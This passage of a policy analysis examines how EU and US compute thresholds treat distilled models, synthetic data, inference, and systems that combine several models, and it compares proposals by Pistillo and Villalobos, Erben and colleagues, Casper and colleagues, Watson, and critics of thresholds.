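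Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data, but both could cover the compute used to generate it, because their lists of what to count may not be complete. The question will rarely matter at the higher threshold of 10^26 operations, since the 200-billion-parameter teacher would have to generate 250 trillion tokens to use that much compute.

### How much compute a teacher saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model as a teacher can cut the compute needed for a new model by a factor of up to about ten. Besides distillation, they include two reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new one, which may go on to surpass it. In reincarnation, the developer uses previously trained agents to train a new one faster.

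| Example | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| TinyBERT, taught by BERT | 7.5 times smaller than BERT |
| DistilBERT, taught by BERT | 40% smaller than BERT |
| MiniMA, taught by Llama 2 7B | 50 times less compute |
| Kickstarted agents | Matched agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps |
| Reincarnated agents | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

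The evidence for a tenfold saving in language models is thin. Four of the examples compare a student with its teacher in size or compute, which doesn't show that the student is as capable. The reinforcement learning results do hold performance fixed, but they come from agents learning particular tasks, and using fewer steps may not reduce FLOP by the same factor.

A fairer test compares the student with an equally good model trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plot data of this kind from the MiniLLM study, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. At that rate, a model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without a teacher would take 4.8 × 10^24 with one. That would still bring it from above the EU threshold to less than half of it, so the loophole doesn't depend on the tenfold figure.

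They propose two remedies. One is to regulate a distilled model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This is close to New York's clause without the $5 million floor, and it would cover the tiny email sorter along with much more capable students. It would not affect R1 or A, B and C, which are all below the EU threshold.

The other remedy is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. A tenfold saving would put the threshold at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. This would cover students of sub-threshold teachers, but the result depends heavily on the estimated saving. The 30-billion-parameter student, at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP before counting any data generation, would be above the EU threshold if the estimate were tenfold, but below it if the estimate were 2.5 times,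 which would set the threshold at 4 × 10^24.

A regulator would also have to decide how much training on a teacher's output makes a model "distilled". A model that learned from 10 billion teacher tokens out of 15 trillion probably saved very little compute, and DeepSeek's base model learned from OpenAI's answers unintentionally. Pistillo and Villalobos think enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. But they point out that a team of six developed Orca, so that number could grow quickly.

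### Whether developers should track synthetic data

The industry submission asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argued that this compute has no direct connection with the data that ends up in a large pre-training run, because developers rarely use an entire generated dataset. It also argued that isolating the compute behind the portions they do use is technically infeasible.

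The final guidelines avoid the second problem by counting everything the teacher generated for a dataset, so nobody has to separate out the useful portion. A developer that runs its own teacher needs only the teacher's active parameter count and the number of tokens it generated. But this strengthens the first objection, because a company that generates data carelessly and discards most of it gets a higher compute total for the same student.

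Compute is harder to track when another company owns the teacher model. A company that buys text generated by a closed model knows how many tokens it received but usually not how many parameters the model used to generate them. The Commission accepts approximations as long as the provider documents its assumptions, but a guess about a rival's model could easily be wrong by more than the permitted 30%. Compute would also be hard to track for datasets that several teams have built over years for several models.

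The AI Act itself gives a strong legal reason to keep the requirement. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts, so the Commission would have struggled to leave it out of guidelines that interpret the Act.

The practical reason to count a teacher model's compute is that generating data and training a model are becoming hard to separate. To make R1's reasoning data, DeepSeek had the model write several answers to each problem, kept the correct ones and trained on them. During reinforcement learning, R1 wrote 16 answers to each question, and the answers' scores determined how its parameters changed. Both methods use compute to write answers that are then used to improve a model's weights. If only one of them counted, a developer near the threshold could move work to the one that didn't.

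Most datasets are too small to justify much record-keeping. A minimum of 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU threshold, would exempt the first 250 billion tokens from the 200-billion-parameter teacher. DeepSeek's dataset would be far below that even if the teacher generated ten answers for each one kept. The minimum should apply to all of a student's synthetic data together, since a developer could otherwise divide 10 trillion tokens into 50 exempt datasets.

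## Proposals to count the compute of a whole system

If a law added up the training compute of every model in a system, A, B and C would total 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the EU threshold. No law does this, and most researchers who propose better ways of counting don't propose it. The closest proposal is a set of accounting principles under which the three models would probably count together if one developer had trained them all. Other proposals add inference compute or replace the count with a score. Counting inference compute would cover a program that sends each question to all three models, but also someone who asks A the same question three times.

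### Adding up the models

The simplest rule would add up the training compute of every model in a system and put the system above the threshold if the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. To apply it, a regulator needs to know which models belong to the system. An assistant might use one model to write answers, a second to search documents and a third to block abusive messages. If the rule counts every model the answer depends on, it counts all three, because the user sees an answer only if the third model doesn't block the message.

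The rule must also specify when to count the compute. Integrators often swap one model for another, so a total calculated at launch would soon be wrong, while with a running total the duties could start and stop repeatedly. In the networks of agents that Tomašev and colleagues expect, the models might differ from one task to the next. A workable rule would probably fix the list of models at release and require a new list after a major change.

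Someone then has to report the total, but the integrator may not know each model's compute. In the EU, the regulator could add up the figures. Erben and colleagues point out that the regulator can already request the information it needs to estimate a model's compute, so the integrator would only have to submit a list of the models.

Cloud companies could help a little. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a cloud company estimates how much compute a customer has used. This total is an upper limit on any single training run by that customer. If one customer trained A, B and C on the same cloud, its total would be at least 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator could ask what it had trained. But the cloud company wouldn't know whether the models had ended up in one product. If three developers used three clouds, each cloud company might see no more than 6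 × 10^24 FLOP.

Even with these points settled, a plain sum gives odd results in some common cases.

Suppose B and C are versions of A, each fine-tuned with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the three models' totals gives 1.81 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting each training run once, as for ten copies of A, gives 6.12 × 10^24 FLOP. The integrator can calculate the second figure only if it knows that B and C came from A, and companies don't always disclose this. Cursor, for example, did not at first say that its model was built on Kimi.

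**An idle component.** Suppose a program sends 999 of every 1,000 questions to A and the other one to C. The sum is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the system is A for almost all purposes. The rule could weight each model's compute by the share of questions it receives, which brings the total back to 6 × 10^24. But when each question goes to only one model, this gives an average, which can't exceed the compute of the largest model. A system that chose among sub-threshold models could then never pass the threshold, however well it chose. The rare questions may also be the important ones, for example if C is a biology model.

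Suppose a small company builds a booking assistant on a rented model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The system's total training compute is above the threshold before the company has trained anything. The rule would give the heaviest duties to every business that builds on a large model, even though the model's provider already has them. Limiting the rule to systems whose models are all below the threshold would solve this, but an integrator that rents several such models would still depend on their developers to tell it, or the regulator, how much compute they used.

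A narrower rule, covering only a company that trains several models and sells them as a single product, would avoid most of these difficulties because the company already has the compute figures. But the experiments on mixtures and teams of models suggest that the models' total compute would be a poor guide to what the product can do.

### Counting inference compute

A developer can train a smaller model and have it use more compute on each request, for instance by writing many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to account for this. Their baseline is the inference compute of a model whose size and training data are in the most efficient proportion. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline usually replaces about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and coding, performance keeps improving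 beyond that point, and 100,000 to a million times the baseline replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

They would convert the excess inference into the training compute it replaces and compare the result with the threshold. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of about 10^11, and its developer uses 10^15 instead. They value this at two orders of magnitude of training, so the model counts as 10^26 and passes the EU threshold. (They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

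The baseline also needs a clearer unit. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model of that size uses per token. An ordinary 500-token answer would take hundreds of times as much, so almost any use of the model would look excessive. The proposal makes more sense if the baseline is one ordinary answer.

On that reading, the rule can be applied to A. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, taking ten times as many samples improved results on a mathematics test as much as using five times the training compute. If the same rate held for A, the figures would be as follows.

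| Answers A writes to each question | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

A program that sends each question to A, B and C and keeps the best reply also uses three answers' worth of inference, so its total would be about 1.3 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. A program that sends each question only to the most suitable model would stay at 6 × 10^24, even if it performed better. The exact figures mean little, because the rate comes from one model on one kind of problem. A larger problem is that A would exceed the threshold at just over two answers per question. Its status would therefore depend on how each customer used it, and A's developer couldn't know in advance which customers would put it over the threshold.

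Pistillo and Villalobos also raise two doubts. First, extra inference makes every request more expensive, so companies may rarely use it to avoid a threshold. Second, for mathematics and coding, the rule would also cover very small models. If extra inference reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP would count as reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They count hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP and even more above 10^22 FLOP.

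*Beyond Training*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, says that existing thresholds ignore inference because they date from a period when a few large laboratories each ran a few very long computations. A regulator can identify the company behind such a computation and attach duties to the resulting model. Inference, by contrast, consists of vast numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Ansari calls the EU's threshold "silent" on inference, which is slightly too strong, since the European Commission counts the inference used to generate private training data.

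Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, but doesn't propose an inference threshold. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use. That rating covers only whether the technology exists, and Ansari finds that it holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited means of attack. None of the 20 is adequate against a state-level deployer. The ratings also involve some judgement. A second rater who checked seven of the mechanisms gave exactly the same rating for five.

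These tools would have trouble with A, B and C. If three hosting companies run the models, each can record the requests it receives, but only the integrator's software combines the models. If the integrator runs open models on its own machines, no outside host receives requests, and Ansari's ratings don't cover that case. A regulator would have to get its information from the integrator, whose cooperation most of the mechanisms already assume. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

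### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues would leave users' inference out of the threshold, because the companies that build on a model decide how much inference to use. But they would count inference that is part of training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

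Their framework for cumulative compute, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has three rules:

- Count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, including computation that creates training inputs from the model's current state.
- Estimate the total from both the hardware and the parameters, then take the geometric mean of the two.
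- Allow developers to leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them.

In the data they examined, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If A's parameters gave 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its chip records gave 8.4 × 10^24, the geometric mean would be 7.1 × 10^24. The 20% allowance is about as large as the error left after this averaging, but it could still determine whether a model near the threshold is counted as exceeding it. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of main training and 2 × 10^24 of smaller operations totals 1.1 × 10^25, but its developer might report only the first figure, which is below the threshold.

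The first rule excludes a program that only calls finished models, since the program doesn't change their parameters. Erben and colleagues say they would not add the models' compute together. They argue that choosing among models, or filtering their answers, typically brings out abilities the models already have, so a combination is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its models has them. This is plausible for a program that picks the best of three replies, but less convincing for a team that divides up a long job, given the 81% improvement that Kim and colleagues found in financial analysis.

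For models that a developer joins into one, the study's advice depends on the method.

| Use of A, B and C, before any further training | Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A program calls them | 6 × 10^24 for each | 6 × 10^24 for each |
| A developer merges their weights | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| A developer makes them the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | 6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

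When merged models share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base's training compute once and add only the compute from training unique to each model. The Commission's guidelines leave open how to count shared ancestors, and this is the more sensible answer.

Erben and colleagues' advice on mixture-of-experts models is harder to defend. They would count only the compute of the largest component, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25, not 10^26. They reason that such a model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had, as does a program that calls several models. But Branch-Train-MiX combines both methods, so the same model would fall under both rules. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence that this would become common, and suggest that regulators reconsider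 if it does.

The study acknowledges that much of its guidance relies on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and that its recommendations would have been different a year earlier. It also expects any definition of cumulative compute to encourage designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose, and it describes the boundary between training and use as disappearing. For composite systems, the most serious problem it acknowledges is that the idea of a separate "model" is becoming unclear, because applying the framework requires identifying a model to decide whose parameters changed.

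They also advise raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A, B and C would fall below that threshold even if their training compute were simply added together.

### Counting everything a developer spends

The first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is to count all the compute a developer uses "upstream of the final AI system", including abandoned branches and the training of teacher models. The paper defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other software. Read literally, the principle means adding together the training compute of A, B and C if one company trained all three for its product.

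The result changes with ownership, because their second principle excludes openly available resources that already existed.

| Who trained A, B and C | Training compute counted for the combined system |
|---|---|
| The company that built the system | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Companies in a formal partnership with it | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Unrelated companies that had published the weights | None |
| Unrelated companies that rent out access | Probably none |

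The last row is uncertain. Casper and colleagues would count resources that a developer buys, including queries to another company's model. They seem to mean the compute those queries use during development, not a share of the compute that trained that model. They also propose a separate cost threshold, partly because a developer knows what it paid for outside services even if it can't find out how much compute they used. Erben and colleagues consider a cost threshold feasible but harder to maintain, because computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year and regulators would have to decide whether to count salaries and experiments.

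A company could try to use the exemption for open resources by publishing A, B and C itself just before building the system. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer released recently, for instance in the six months before development began. A company that waited seven months would qualify for the exemption, but competitors could use its models in the meantime.

Their third principle exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. If C served purely as a safety monitor, its developer could try to exclude all 6 × 10^24 FLOP of its training, reducing the total to 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, a model like C that checks code for dangerous flaws will probably also improve the code.

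Casper and colleagues write mainly about the development of individual models and not about any specific law. They suggest that legislators might regulate developers or "model families" where several models are very similar, but they leave the details to others and stop short of proposing aggregation. Their principles still suit the narrower rule for a company that trains several models for one product. A regulator could also use the itemised accounts they want developers to submit to see which models had gone into the product.

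### Watson's weighted score

In *Beyond Compute* (2025), Watson proposes a broader score in which training compute plays a small part. She lists 13 factors, including inference, autonomy, deceptiveness and the use of other models. An assessor would rate a system on each factor, for example from 0 to 10, multiply each rating by the factor's weight and add the results. Watson discusses groups of agents and cites work on polling several models to get a better combined answer, so the score is meant to capture systems like A, B and C.

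The table compares A alone with the three models working as a team. The ratings are invented, and the other nine factors stay the same.

| Factor | Weight | A alone | A, B and C | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, including the ability to create sub-agents | 11% | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Inference compute | 9% | 3 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Novel architectures, including "swarm intelligence" | 7% | 0 | 5 | 0.35 |
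| Scaffolding and tool use, including other models | 4% | 2 | 8 | 0.24 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.10** |

The combination scores 1.1 points higher out of 10, but it's impossible to tell whether that difference matters, because Watson sets no score at which duties begin. She doesn't explain how she arrived at the weights either. Training compute has a weight of 7%, so moving from the lowest rating to the highest adds only 0.7 points. The direction of some factors is also unclear. For example, value alignment has a weight of 8%, and if a high rating means good alignment, a safer system gets a higher score.

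The list could help an assessor decide what to examine in a composite system. The weights are not usable in a law without evidence that the total predicts capability or harm.

### Whether compute is worth repairing

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, disputes the assumption behind most of these proposals that compute remains a useful guide to what a model can do. She calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argues that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If she is right, adding up the compute of several models would not give a reliable measure either.

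Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked at the White House science office, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that AI companies want to use less compute because it costs money, whether or not a law gives them another reason. He contrasted them with banks, which US law can sort by size because they generally want to grow. He cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, and experiments in which merging open models produced a better one with very little compute. Ball opposed using thresholds to trigger the regulation of models but would accept them for reporting.

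Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, identifies more specific faults in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter:

- **Some training adds much more capability than other training.** OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. These compute figures are guesses, and o1 also used more inference.
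- **Developers spend compute in places that many counts leave out.** Examples include teacher models, reward models and synthetic data. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as the model's pre-training budget.
- **Abilities in use also depend on tools and software.** A coding program such as Claude Code can do much more than the model inside it could do alone.

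Better accounting could fix much of the second fault. Adding up the training compute of A, B and C would not fix the third, because the total would be the same whether the program connecting them was excellent or useless. It would make the first worse, because it would treat every operation in three different training processes as equally valuable.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these facts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but still recommend counting only pre-training. They reply to Hooker that the threshold is only an initial filter to select models for closer study. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be far too expensive for start-ups. It suggests counting inference or covering models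 with "similar capabilities" if training compute becomes less informative, and admits that this is "a bit of a fudge".

This defence is persuasive for single models, but it gives little support to summing compute across a whole system. Nobody could estimate that sum early and easily, because it depends on other companies' records and the integrator's latest choice of components. The narrower rule for a single developer avoids that problem.

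Some critics would use a different trigger. The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition of frontier models based on capabilities, which regulators could revise as the technology changes. Regulators could directly test the program that runs A, B and C, but only after someone had built it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A large company that trained all three models could then have duties without anyone adding up their compute, but if three small developers trained the models and a small integrator combined them, probably none of them would have duties.
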